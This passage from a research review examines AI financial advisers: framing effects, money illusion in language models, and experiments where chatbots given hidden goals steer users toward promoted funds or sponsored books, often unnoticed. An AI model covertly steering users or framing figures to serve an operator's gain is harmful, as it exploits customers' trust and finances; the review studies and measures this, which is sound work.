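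In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make players prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so it could not give the target more wins. Players still chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary assigned wins to the target when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to notice them.

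In a second game, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, rarer one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, not how many of each appeared. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third game, people could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously early on to build trust, then cut repayments sharply. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap. The same method can therefore help people or exploit them, depending on the goal.

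Only the second game resembles a presentation effect, because there the adversary rearranged the same material. In the other two, it controlled what people won, which an adviser describing a fund cannot do. The adversary also needed a good model of its opponents. In simulations, an adversary trained on human data got human-like players to choose its target 76% of the time, compared with only 58% for one trained to exploit a standard learning algorithm. A firm with detailed records of how its customers respond to different displays would already have that kind of data.

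*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by analysing two of the games with much smaller networks, which are easier to interpret. In the game with two squares, the adversary changed how people behaved after failing to win, while their response to winning stayed about the same. About 36% of players resisted it. The researchers could partly predict who would be susceptible from how people had played without an adversary (a correlation of −0.60 with their baseline tendencies). That supports the more worrying part of Williams and colleagues' results, since a system can target susceptible people only if it can identify them in advance.

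### The missing test in finance

No study appears to have tested this mechanism directly in finance. The closest, *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026), describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward designed for financial advice, with explicit safety constraints, rather than on approval or engagement. The trained model did better than the strongest commercial model in the comparison, both in an AI judge's assessment and on a statistical estimate of how its advice would affect gross profit. It also had the lowest estimated risk of losses.

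The result is encouraging because it suggests that a developer who rewards good outcomes can get better advice. But the judge and the profit estimate ranked the other models differently, so even here, advice that read well did not always work well. The experiment did not test whether the wording of the advice had changed.

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) examined the advice that GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models gave for 1,000 invented clients. For most of the models, a client's self-reported risk tolerance largely determined the recommended portfolio, while income had very little influence. A model that has learned to please people might well recommend the portfolio they seem to want, but so might a model that follows a crude rule of thumb from its training text. The study did not compare versions of a model trained on different rewards, so its results cannot show which explanation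 is correct.

Researchers could run a direct experiment, and could begin without training a model. They would write pairs of answers about the same fund that differed only in how they stated the fee, the return or the share price. Each participant would see one answer, rate it and decide how much to invest, with a bonus that depended on the result. About 1,500 people per version would usually be enough to detect a difference between 60% and 55% approval. If approval and investment did not differ between versions, there would be no presentation effect for training to amplify.

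If they did differ, the researchers could train four copies of the same model:

1. One copy would learn from users' approval.
2. Another would learn from how much users invested.
3. A third would learn from whether users could correctly say afterwards what the fund would cost them.
4. The last would learn from randomly shuffled ratings, to reveal any changes that training causes whatever the reward.

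The researchers would choose β and would have measured the differences in reward in the first stage, so they could use the formula to predict roughly how far each copy should move. They could then ask all four copies about products that were not in the training data and count how often each format came up.

The test should include both cases where a percentage makes the fee look smaller and cases where a dollar amount does, because a rise in the use of percentages alone would not prove exploitation. The model might have come to prefer percentages in general. A 1% fee is $5 a year on a balance of $500 and $5,000 on a balance of $500,000, so a seller would probably rather quote dollars to the first customer and a percentage to the second. If the copies trained on approval or investment switched formats in this way and the others did not, that would be strong evidence that the reward had taught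 them to use the effect. Testing the learned wording on a final group of participants would show whether it changed what people bought.

Repeated rounds of training need many ratings, so researchers would be tempted to simulate the investors. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, shows how to make such simulations more realistic. It adjusted its simulated investors to match the behaviour of real ones, using data from 7,199 users, and checked the results against people held back from that process. The checks compared the riskiness of portfolios and how investors responded to rising and falling markets. A simulation can pass them and still react to "$500 a year" quite differently from a person, so the first stage of the experiment would still need real people.

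## Whether language models correct errors about nominal values or repeat them

An AI adviser that has learned mistakes about nominal values from human text may repeat them, but it could also catch them when users make them. The most direct evidence comes from Ciganovic and colleagues, who tested six models on the money-illusion questions of Shafir and colleagues.

### Money illusion in six models

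The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all in their free chat versions. Each model answered each of twelve scenarios ten times, for 60 answers per scenario. In early trials the models often avoided answering directly, so the researchers added an instruction to answer in the requested format.

| Question | Answer | Models | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
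| Who is better off economically? | Ann (2% rise, no inflation) | 98% | 71% |
| Who is happier? | Barbara (5% rise, 4% inflation) | 53% | 64% |
| Who is more likely to leave? | Barbara | 82% | 35% |
| Who made the best house sale? | Adam (the only real gain) | 98% | 37% |
| Which contract, described in real terms? | Market price | 100% | 81% |
| Which contract, described in nominal terms? | Market price | 60% | 59% |
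| Which contract, described neutrally? | Market price | 72% | 54% |
| Who made the better deal on books? | Tom (larger nominal margin) | 77% | 87% |

The models made almost no mistakes on the pay rises and house sales when the question was purely economic. Another question asked what it costs the owner to drink a bottle of wine bought years ago for $20 that now sells for $75. The correct answer is $75, because the owner gives up the chance to sell it, and 97% of the models' answers gave that figure, compared with 20% of people's.

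The models were less reliable on the contracts. They chose the market price less often when the description changed from real to nominal terms, with a drop of 40 percentage points compared with 22 among the Americans. The real-terms description strongly hints at the seller's real profit, but a model that always adjusted for inflation would choose the same way without the hint. With the neutral description, the models still chose the fixed price in 28% of answers.

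Purely nominal price changes also had some effect. After a 25% rise in all pay and prices, a third of answers showed less willingness to buy the armchair, and 30% showed more willingness to sell the desk. These errors were in the same direction as the Americans' but somewhat less common.

Ciganovic and colleagues combined the six models' answers, so readers cannot tell whether every model gave mixed answers about the contracts or two or three of them always chose the fixed price. Because answers from the same model may be alike, 60 answers from six models are also weaker evidence than answers from 60 different people.

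### The bookshop question

Timing may partly explain the models' worst result on an economic question. Tom's shop paid $20 a copy for a book and sold 100 copies for $44 each. Joe's shop bought the same edition a year later, after 10% inflation, for $22 a copy and sold 100 copies for $45 each. Tom made $24 a copy and Joe made $23, and 77% of the models' answers said Tom had made the better deal.

The claim that Tom did better is correct if he sold his book a year before Joe did, because his margin was then larger in both nominal and real terms. It is wrong if they sold at the same time, because the $20 that Tom's shop paid a year earlier is worth $22 in current money, which leaves a real margin of $22 against Joe's $23. Joe also got a dollar more for an identical book.

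Ciganovic and colleagues' summary of the question leaves the timing unclear, but they report giving the models the original wording. In Mees and Franses's adaptation for Beijing, both clerks have "just sold" their books. Joe therefore seems to be the right answer, and most of the models seem to have been wrong, although some may have misread the dates rather than overlooked inflation. It is still odd that the models ignored the old purchase price of the wine but relied on that of the books.

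### Predicting the mistake

In almost every answer, Ann was better off economically, but in about half, Barbara, who had the larger nominal rise, was happier. At least some of the models could therefore work out the real value of a pay rise and also predict that people would respond to its nominal value.

That combination could help or harm a user. Suppose a saver is pleased with an account that pays 5% when inflation is 4%. An adviser that can predict this reaction has a good reason to point out that the real gain is just under 1%, but one rewarded for keeping the saver's money at the bank could use the same prediction to emphasize the 5%. This is an inference, because Ciganovic and colleagues asked the models about invented workers and did not give them anyone to persuade.

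The models' predictions about people were also inconsistent. In 82% of answers, they predicted that Barbara was more likely than Ann to leave for another firm, while most Americans had chosen Ann. In their conclusion, Ciganovic and colleagues group this question with those on which the models resembled people, but these percentages show a difference. In another scenario, one firm gave some of its editors a 1% rise in a year without inflation, and another gave some of its editors a 10% rise in a year of 9% inflation. These rises are almost equal in real terms, but in 58% of answers the models predicted that the editor with the 1% rise was more likely to leave, as did 57% of Americans.

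Accurate predictions about people would matter most when an adviser is dealing with a new product or a new kind of customer and has no record of which wording works.

### When the same facts produce different advice

Models can be susceptible to presentation effects themselves. If a user describes an investment by its chance of failure, perhaps because a firm's brochure did, the model may respond differently than if the user had given the chance of success.

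Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether language models change their advice when the same odds are given as a chance of failure instead of a chance of success. They used 240 scenarios, each describing a decision such as whether to make an investment. A quarter were about finance, and the rest were about health, careers and education, or legal and consumer rights. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

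The recommendation changed in 32.4% of the pairs, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of pairs. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when it saw the chance of success and "no" when it saw the chance of failure. The share of pairs in which the recommendation changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini.

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so Zhang and colleagues also repeated questions to three of the models without changing the wording. The recommendation changed 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the wording switched between success and failure.

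Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on these three models. When they told a model to work out the other probability and base its advice on both, the changes fell from 34% to 23%. When they stated both probabilities in the question, the changes fell to 7%, no more than the models' ordinary variation. This supports the idea that software can protect people by converting everything to a common format, though consistency doesn't guarantee that the advice is good.

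More information can also make some models less sensitive to wording, but not all. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose a safe option far less often when the question described the outcomes as losses rather than gains. For GPT-4.1, the gap between the two wordings was 62 percentage points without further information and 4 points with four information cards available. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 60 points without the cards and 66 with them.

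Warning a model about bias is even less dependable. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models and found that the order of two options affected the models' choice in 30% to 66% of comparisons. Prompts meant to counter bias greatly reduced how often the models chose the first answer in a list, but they barely reduced the order effect in two-way comparisons and made some judgements about probability slightly worse.

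### Currencies, units and share prices

Gains and losses differ from nominal values, and only a few experiments have changed the size of the numbers while keeping the facts the same. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for features such as a view, first with prices in Hong Kong dollars and then in US dollars (about eight Hong Kong dollars to one US dollar). A model that judged prices by the size of the number would have seemed willing to pay far more when the prices were in US dollars. Some estimates changed, but the results were broadly similar in the two currencies.

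*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. Five commercial models played a game in which they could cooperate or not, and the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by the same number. In standard theory this is the same game in different units, so the models' rates of cooperation should not have changed, but they shifted substantially. A possible defence is that the models treated larger numbers as higher stakes, and a person might also reasonably behave differently when playing for $1,000 instead of $1.

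*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models responded coherently to economic content when choosing portfolios, but were sometimes also affected by financially irrelevant features of the menu of options. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better in an ordinary conversation.

No published study appears to have asked models whether a share is cheaper after a stock split, or whether they would recommend a different fund if fees were stated in dollars instead of percentages. Both would be easy to test. A current model would very likely explain a split correctly if asked, but it is harder to predict whether it would invest the same amount in a $5 share as in an otherwise identical $500 share if nobody drew attention to the price.

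### Advice that depends on one answer

Presentation effects can also influence an AI adviser through what users say about themselves. Ross and Lo measured how much language models relied on a client's stated risk tolerance by fitting simple statistical models that predicted the advice from the client's details. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o's allocation to shares and 55% for GPT-5.4's.

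Requiring the models to search the web reduced these figures only slightly, to 81% and 51%. For the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, the figure rose from 54% to 63%. When they searched, the GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, examined how this reliance affects the advice real people receive. They used a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how willing they were to take risks, with four possible answers. Among households where the same person responded both times, 41% gave a different answer the second time. The researchers then gave seven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the profiles of 800 households, changing only that answer.

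For households whose answer had changed, the recommended proportion of savings in shares moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On savings of $100,000, that is at least $24,000. Asking the same question twice moved the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Bakshi and colleagues also rewrote the instructions in three ways, for example by telling the model to act in the client's best interest. None of the rewrites changed the average effect of the risk answer by more than 2.5 points. The model's reliance on that answer is therefore robust to these changes in wording, but this doesn't show that the advice itself is.

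A person's stated attitude to risk can vary with mood, recent news and how someone asks the question. Suppose a trading app shows a customer large dollar gains, and its adviser then asks about risk. If the display makes the customer answer one level more boldly, the adviser could turn that small change into a much riskier portfolio, even though it handled every number correctly. Nobody has tested this sequence, but each step is plausible.

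A follow-up question may prevent much of the damage. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues had the adviser check the answer with the client before recommending anything. When the client corrected the answer, the average change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. Telling the model that such answers are unreliable worked less well, because it pushed cautious clients towards a generic portfolio. The model then recommended that clients unwilling to take any risk hold 22% in shares instead of 4%.

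### Talking people out of financial mistakes

To protect a user from an error, an adviser must avoid the error itself and also change the user's mind. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three experiments on this with US adults in full-time work. Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions, such as the idea that commission-free trading costs nothing, on a scale from −100 to 100. They explained why they believed the one they agreed with most, and some then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o.

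In the first experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to argue for the opposite view and gave it reasons they had collected from finance professors. The 239 participants in the analysis also discussed a statement with no right answer, such as "cats are better pets than dogs". Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the other statement. The change persisted ten days later among the 114 people who returned.

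The second experiment, with 721 people, compared different kinds of conversation. A chatbot told to correct the misconception lowered belief in it by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did. A chatbot told to discuss the belief neutrally had no average benefit, and 27.6% of the people who used it became at least five points more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task.

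In the third experiment, conversations matched to the participant's level of financial knowledge lowered belief by 54 points. The effect was about half as large when the chatbot talked down to participants, and they found the chatbot less convincing and less competent.

These effects are large for a short conversation, but the methods may have inflated them. The researchers chose each person's strongest belief, which would probably have weakened a little anyway. An analysis of the first experiment that allowed for this put the extra fall at about 18 points. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people who had sent too few relevant messages, but only from the group that received the corrective chatbot. Both experiments measured beliefs rather than investments, and none of the ten misconceptions concerned inflation or low share prices.

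Ross and colleagues call the neutral conversations undirected, but they instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and not to change the person's mind. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction and might object to an obvious mistake, so it might do less harm than they found. However, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the misconceptions itself, on average it agreed with several of them.

Ross and colleagues warned that firms offering chatbots for general engagement could make misconceptions worse. If a firm rewards agreeable answers, its adviser might become like the neutral chatbot even if nobody asked for neutrality. The successful chatbot is also risky because it was a persuasion tool, and a seller could give it different arguments.

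### Users who never mention inflation

All the questions about pay and house sales stated the inflation rate, but most savers will not. Someone who asks whether a 4% savings account is any good has left out the inflation rate, which matters most, and an adviser can answer fluently without mentioning it. Ciganovic and colleagues' results show that models can usually adjust for inflation when given the rate, but not that they bring it up unprompted.

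The adviser may also need to look up the current rate. Ross and Lo found that a model almost never searched the web when it merely had the option, and ran a search for only 0.7% of clients when the instructions encouraged it. When the instructions required a search, the model ran one nearly every time. The operator's instructions could therefore determine whether a customer gets an up-to-date comparison.

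Users' questions will probably vary with what they already know. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), which generated advice from the prompts of 952 respondents, reports that both the prompts and the advice differed between people with more and less financial literacy. If people who understand inflation are more likely to ask about it, AI advisers will help them first, although others need the correction more.

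Some of the questions were probably also in the models' training data. Some replies identified the scenario as money illusion, and a few cited the original study. Recognizing the questions may have helped the models with the house sales, a well-known example, but it cannot have been enough on its own, because they did worse on the contracts and the bookshop, which come from the same study. A question about a new product with unfamiliar numbers would be a fairer test.

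Ciganovic and colleagues used free chat versions, which are a reasonable guide to what many people see, but companies can change them without notice and may offer paying customers stronger models. All six models are now about a year old. Newer ones are probably better at the arithmetic, though the much more recent models that Bakshi and colleagues tested still relied heavily on one answer.

This evidence gives fairly good support to the claim that AI advisers can protect people from errors about nominal values, but much weaker support to the claim that they will do so by default. The most promising results came when someone had designed the conversation to help, by stating both probabilities, checking a client's answer or telling the chatbot to correct a mistake. An independent agent could do these things for every product it compares. A bank could do them too, but it could also offer an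 adviser that accurately answers each question about its 4% account and discusses inflation only if the customer brings it up.

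## How far an AI adviser can steer a financial choice unnoticed

An adviser that says only true things can still work towards a goal its user does not share. A bank's adviser, for example, could praise the 4% account and leave out inflation. Several research teams have given language models such goals and measured how far people followed the models' advice and how many noticed. The researchers wrote the goals into the models' instructions, so these experiments test what an operator could do deliberately rather than what a model learns from users' ratings.

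### Choosing between two funds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and covered public policy, health and finance. The finance studies had 3,309 participants.

The finance participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They split an imaginary $1,000 (£1,000 in the UK, 100,000 rupees in India) between two invented funds, aiming for the most profit over five years. In the UK and the US, one was a steady fund of large companies that might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one. The other was a technology fund that might gain or lose 25% or more. Participants then learned more about the funds in one of three ways and split the money again:

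- The control group read six information cards, three in favour of one fund and three against the other.
- The second group talked to a model with a hidden goal of promoting one fund. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- The third group talked to a model with the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
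|---|---|---|---|
| Moved most of the money to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% (odds ratio 3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Strengthened an existing preference for it | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Invested a cash bonus in their chosen split | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Asked to speak to a professional adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |

The first row covers people who had initially put most of their money in the other fund. The second row covers people who already favoured the promoted fund or had split their money evenly, and counts those who moved at least half of the remainder into the promoted fund.

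An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. In the group whose model used tactics, 327 people switched funds and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. In the card group, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44, but people in the tactics group were less than twice as likely to switch (65% compared with 35%). The differences in the last row of the table could be due to chance.

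The bonus was the only test with real money. Participants received an extra $1, or a similar sum in local currency, and could keep it or invest it in the split they had just chosen. They believed that a replay of past markets would then double it, halve it or leave it unchanged. The researchers counted anyone who invested, whichever fund they favoured, so the result shows that the conversations made people more willing to invest in their chosen split, but not that they put more money into the promoted fund. Investing was not clearly a mistake either, because the steady fund, as described, would double the dollar in a good year and return all of it in a bad one.

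The cards were as one-sided as the models, so the odds ratios compare a persuasive conversation with persuasive reading material. Even an honest chatbot might have changed more minds than the cards, because people could ask it questions. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from the hidden goal. Results differed between India and the other two countries on most of the finance measures, so the averages may not apply to any one country.

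In the finance studies by Akbulut and colleagues, every chatbot was trying to sell participants a particular fund. When asked whether the chatbot's main priority had been helping them make the best decision for themselves, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, whether or not their chatbot had been instructed to use manipulative tactics. The researchers did not ask whether participants suspected a hidden goal.

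### Pressure added little

The instructions to use manipulative tactics made surprisingly little difference. In the finance studies, they significantly increased the number of people who strengthened an existing preference but had no clear effect on the other outcomes.

Akbulut and colleagues had a second AI model search the transcripts for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses from models instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of responses from models given only the hidden goal. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because that was where they had checked the second model's accuracy. The rates in the finance conversations are therefore unknown.

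In the policy conversations, the two models differed greatly in their use of cues but not significantly in their influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while disparaging a group or casting doubt on institutions was associated with more. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. The judge was also unreliable on borderline cases, with 57% accuracy on a set that contained many of them. A more likely reason for the similar influence is that both models gave one-sided arguments, which were persuasive enough without threats or guilt.

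*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result with 233 people and GPT-4o. Half faced emotional dilemmas. The other half faced what the researchers called financial decisions, which were shopping choices about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and an online clothes shop. Each choice had one suitable option and three bad ones, such as a product over budget or an unreviewed one available only by pre-order. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

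In the shopping scenarios, people who talked to a neutral chatbot shifted to a bad option, or from one bad option to another, in 28.3% of decisions. This rose to 61.4% with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, and to 59.6% when the chatbot also had a list of eleven psychological strategies. These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral chatbot, which would make the gap smaller. Shifts towards the best option fell from 31.7% with the neutral chatbot to about 5% with either chatbot that had a hidden goal.

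Comparing against a neutral chatbot tests the hidden goal better than comparing against cards, although each group had only about 40 people and nobody spent any money. The result also suggests that an operator would not need expertise in manipulation. Someone checking an adviser's instructions might find only a preference for certain products and no mention of how to persuade anyone.

Most participants still found the chatbots helpful: 97.5% with the neutral one, 86.8% with the one that had a hidden goal and 78.9% with the one that also had strategies. When participants gave their general impressions, none in the neutral group mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13.2% in the hidden-goal group and 28.9% in the group whose chatbot also had strategies. More may have suspected influence without mentioning it, since nobody asked them directly. The strategies may have made the chatbot's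 influence easier to notice without making it more persuasive, but the groups were too small to be sure.

### Sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues measured detection more directly. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US pick a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. One in five of the books each person saw was "sponsored". The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they suited the reader no better or worse than the others. People who used a chatbot talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

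| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

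About 20% would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade.

The accuracy column gives the proportion of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, so the figure is lower than the share of people who noticed something. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% reported some bias, and those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

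The chatbot that hid its intent gives the best estimate of how much steering can go unnoticed. It was less persuasive than the open version, but people still chose sponsored books about 14 percentage points more often than with the chatbot that only listed them first, and only 14.6% reported any bias.

Afterwards, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Around a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with persuading chatbots and by about one point in the search group. Salvi and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so people lost little by following the chatbot, which may have contributed to the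 result. A financial firm would more likely promote the products that earn it the most, often at its customers' expense.

### Why the labels did so little

People in the labelled group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside those books throughout. Even so, 55.5% of them chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of the unlabelled group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a very slight rise. The comparison is also somewhat less secure because the labelled trial took place a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants.

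Salvi and colleagues suspected that people saw the sponsorship label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. That would explain why so few identified the promoted books despite the labels. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

This result is a problem for Peirce's view that investors can protect themselves once they know about a conflict of interest, but a reader has little reason to avoid a sponsored book if it sounds enjoyable. An investor who learns that a bank earns twice as much from one fund as from another has a much better reason to be wary, especially if the notice gives the extra cost in dollars. The experiment is good evidence that a one-word label is weak, but it is less informative about disclosures that include what the conflict could cost investors.

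### Did the presentation of numbers play a part?

All three teams classified persuasive tactics, but none had a category for prices, units, percentages or inflation.

In a study by Salvi and colleagues, the persuading chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for almost every sponsored book and rarely for the others. They often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes, and gave the others more caveats and flatter descriptions. They rarely made outright false claims. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives with caveats or dull descriptions. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the link may not be causal, but it suggests how an adviser could steer a choice without saying anything false. For example, it could describe its own bank's fund in an enthusiastic paragraph and a cheaper rival in one accurate sentence.

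Giving different facts about two funds is selective emphasis, whereas a pure presentation effect requires the same facts about both. Sabour and colleagues came slightly closer to a presentation effect with "diversion", which made up 23.1% of the strategy-equipped chatbot's responses about shopping. Their example, "Let's not focus on the price right now", draws attention away from the price but does not state it in a more flattering form.

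The models had opportunities to use nominal presentation. In the DeepMind studies, the fund descriptions gave returns both as percentages and in money, such as 8% and $80, so a model could have repeated whichever sounded better. One of the cards against the steady fund carried a warning that inflation might outpace its growth, and leaving this out would have helped a model promote the fund. Sabour and colleagues told their chatbot to promote a clothes shop with a subscription of $10 a month, which could also be stated as $120 a year. Nobody counted which version the models used, so nominal presentation may or may not have contributed to the steering.

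Akbulut and colleagues also asked the finance participants whether savings that earn 1% during 2% inflation will buy more or less after a year. They did not report whether people who got this wrong were easier to steer. They plan to release their data, which might let others check.

The experiments also provide little evidence that models steer people without instructions. Akbulut and colleagues generated policy conversations between the model and simulated users. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of the model's responses when its only task was to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro seldom pressured people when it had no hidden goal, though checking for the eight cues would not detect subtler methods, such as describing a rival product dully.

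### Who pays for influence

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised advertising revenue within six weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. Google had added advertisements to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December.

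The companies' stated rules were still fairly cautious in May 2026, when *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed them. ChatGPT could show advertisements below its answers to people on its Free and Go plans. Google could place them above, below or, in some countries, inside its summaries, and Microsoft showed them in Copilot. Perplexity, an AI search company, stated that advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products. The advertisements were generally labelled clearly, so they resemble the sponsored listings in the book experiment, which had little effect, more than they resemble the chatbots instructed to persuade.

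*Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle instruction to favour a sponsor, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In a follow-up with twelve models, the most effective user request was, as the title suggests, to ask for a table. It reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. This supports the idea that putting products on the same terms protects people, but only those who think to ask will benefit.

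Companies can also try to influence AI recommendations without buying ads. Aiso, a marketing firm, helps brands become more visible in AI answers. An investment company could use such a service to get its funds mentioned more often, and the chatbot's operator might never know.

Banks and brokers keep the fees when an AI adviser sells their own funds, so they can profit from steering customers without an advertiser paying them. None of these experiments tested a bank's or broker's own assistant, so the results show what such a firm could gain by steering customers, but not whether any firm does.

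### What books can say about savings

These results may not hold for larger financial decisions, because the stakes were tiny. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and a bad choice wasted an evening at most. The $1,000 portfolio was imaginary. People choosing where to put their life savings will probably take longer, ask someone they trust and compare the advice with other information, as most people in Yonder's survey who had used AI to invest said they did. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind warned that behaviour in its controlled studies does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

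The DeepMind results give this objection some support. The conversations raised the share of people who switched funds by 27 to 30 percentage points when the money was imaginary, but raised the share who invested the real bonus by only 8 to 10. The two tests involved different choices, so the smaller effect may have had causes other than the use of real money. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the larger figure applies to real savings.

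Savings are harder to judge than books, because readers know their own tastes and soon find out whether they like the book they chose. Checking the facts will not help much if the adviser has said nothing false. Each experiment covered only one session. A customer who talks to the same adviser every week might come to trust it more, or eventually notice that it always recommends the same company.

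Even a much weaker effect could be worth a lot to a firm. In the book experiment, instructions to persuade raised sponsored choices by about 34 percentage points compared with listing the sponsored books first. Suppose a bank's adviser raised choices of the bank's preferred fund by only three points among a million customers choosing between two similar funds. If each customer invested $10,000 and the preferred fund charged half a percentage point more, 30,000 people would each pay an extra $50 a year, which hardly any of them would notice. The bank would collect an extra $1.5 million a year.

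Trials with real savings would provide better evidence, but researchers cannot ethically talk people into losing large amounts of money. They also cannot learn much from ordinary conversations. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 real discussions of possible purchases from Aiso's records. Only 18 included a later message from the user about the same purchase, and no user in those 18 reported buying anything or deciding against it. The sample was small and mostly about travel, but the difficulty is general, because people usually decide after they close the chat.

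Surveys can only partly fill the gap. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. Almost exactly the same share said information from a chatbot had put them off a purchase. Neither figure shows whether the advice was good or whether anyone had paid for it. A bank or broker could find out far more because it can match each conversation with what the customer does next.

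## How to test an AI adviser for exploitation of presentation

None of the persuasion experiments counted which units the chatbots used, although that is fairly easy to do. A full test for exploitation has to check three things separately: whether wording sways the adviser itself, whether the adviser chooses its wording according to what it or its operator gains, and whether that wording changes what users do.

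The answers can differ. An adviser might recommend a share more often after a split because it had learned to call low-priced shares cheap, even though nobody gained from the mistake. Another might state fees in whichever unit makes its operator's funds look better, but have no effect because customers work out the cost anyway.

### Giving the adviser the same facts twice

A paired-description test gives the adviser the same facts in two equivalent forms and compares its answers. Three kinds of pair cover the main effects:

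- **Share prices.** An investor is offered ten shares at $500 each, or 100 shares at $50 each in the same company, as if it had split its shares ten for one.
- **Inflation.** Over a year in which prices rise 5%, $10,000 in a savings account grows to $10,400, or to an amount that buys what $9,905 buys now.
- **Fees.** A fund charges 1% a year on a balance of $50,000, or $500 a year on the same balance.

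The tester asks for a recommendation many times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. In an invented example, an adviser recommends the $50 shares in 42% of 1,000 runs and the $500 shares in 36% of another 1,000. The effect of the wording is the difference between these percentages, the same measure as in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). Its standard error, which indicates how far the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

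√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

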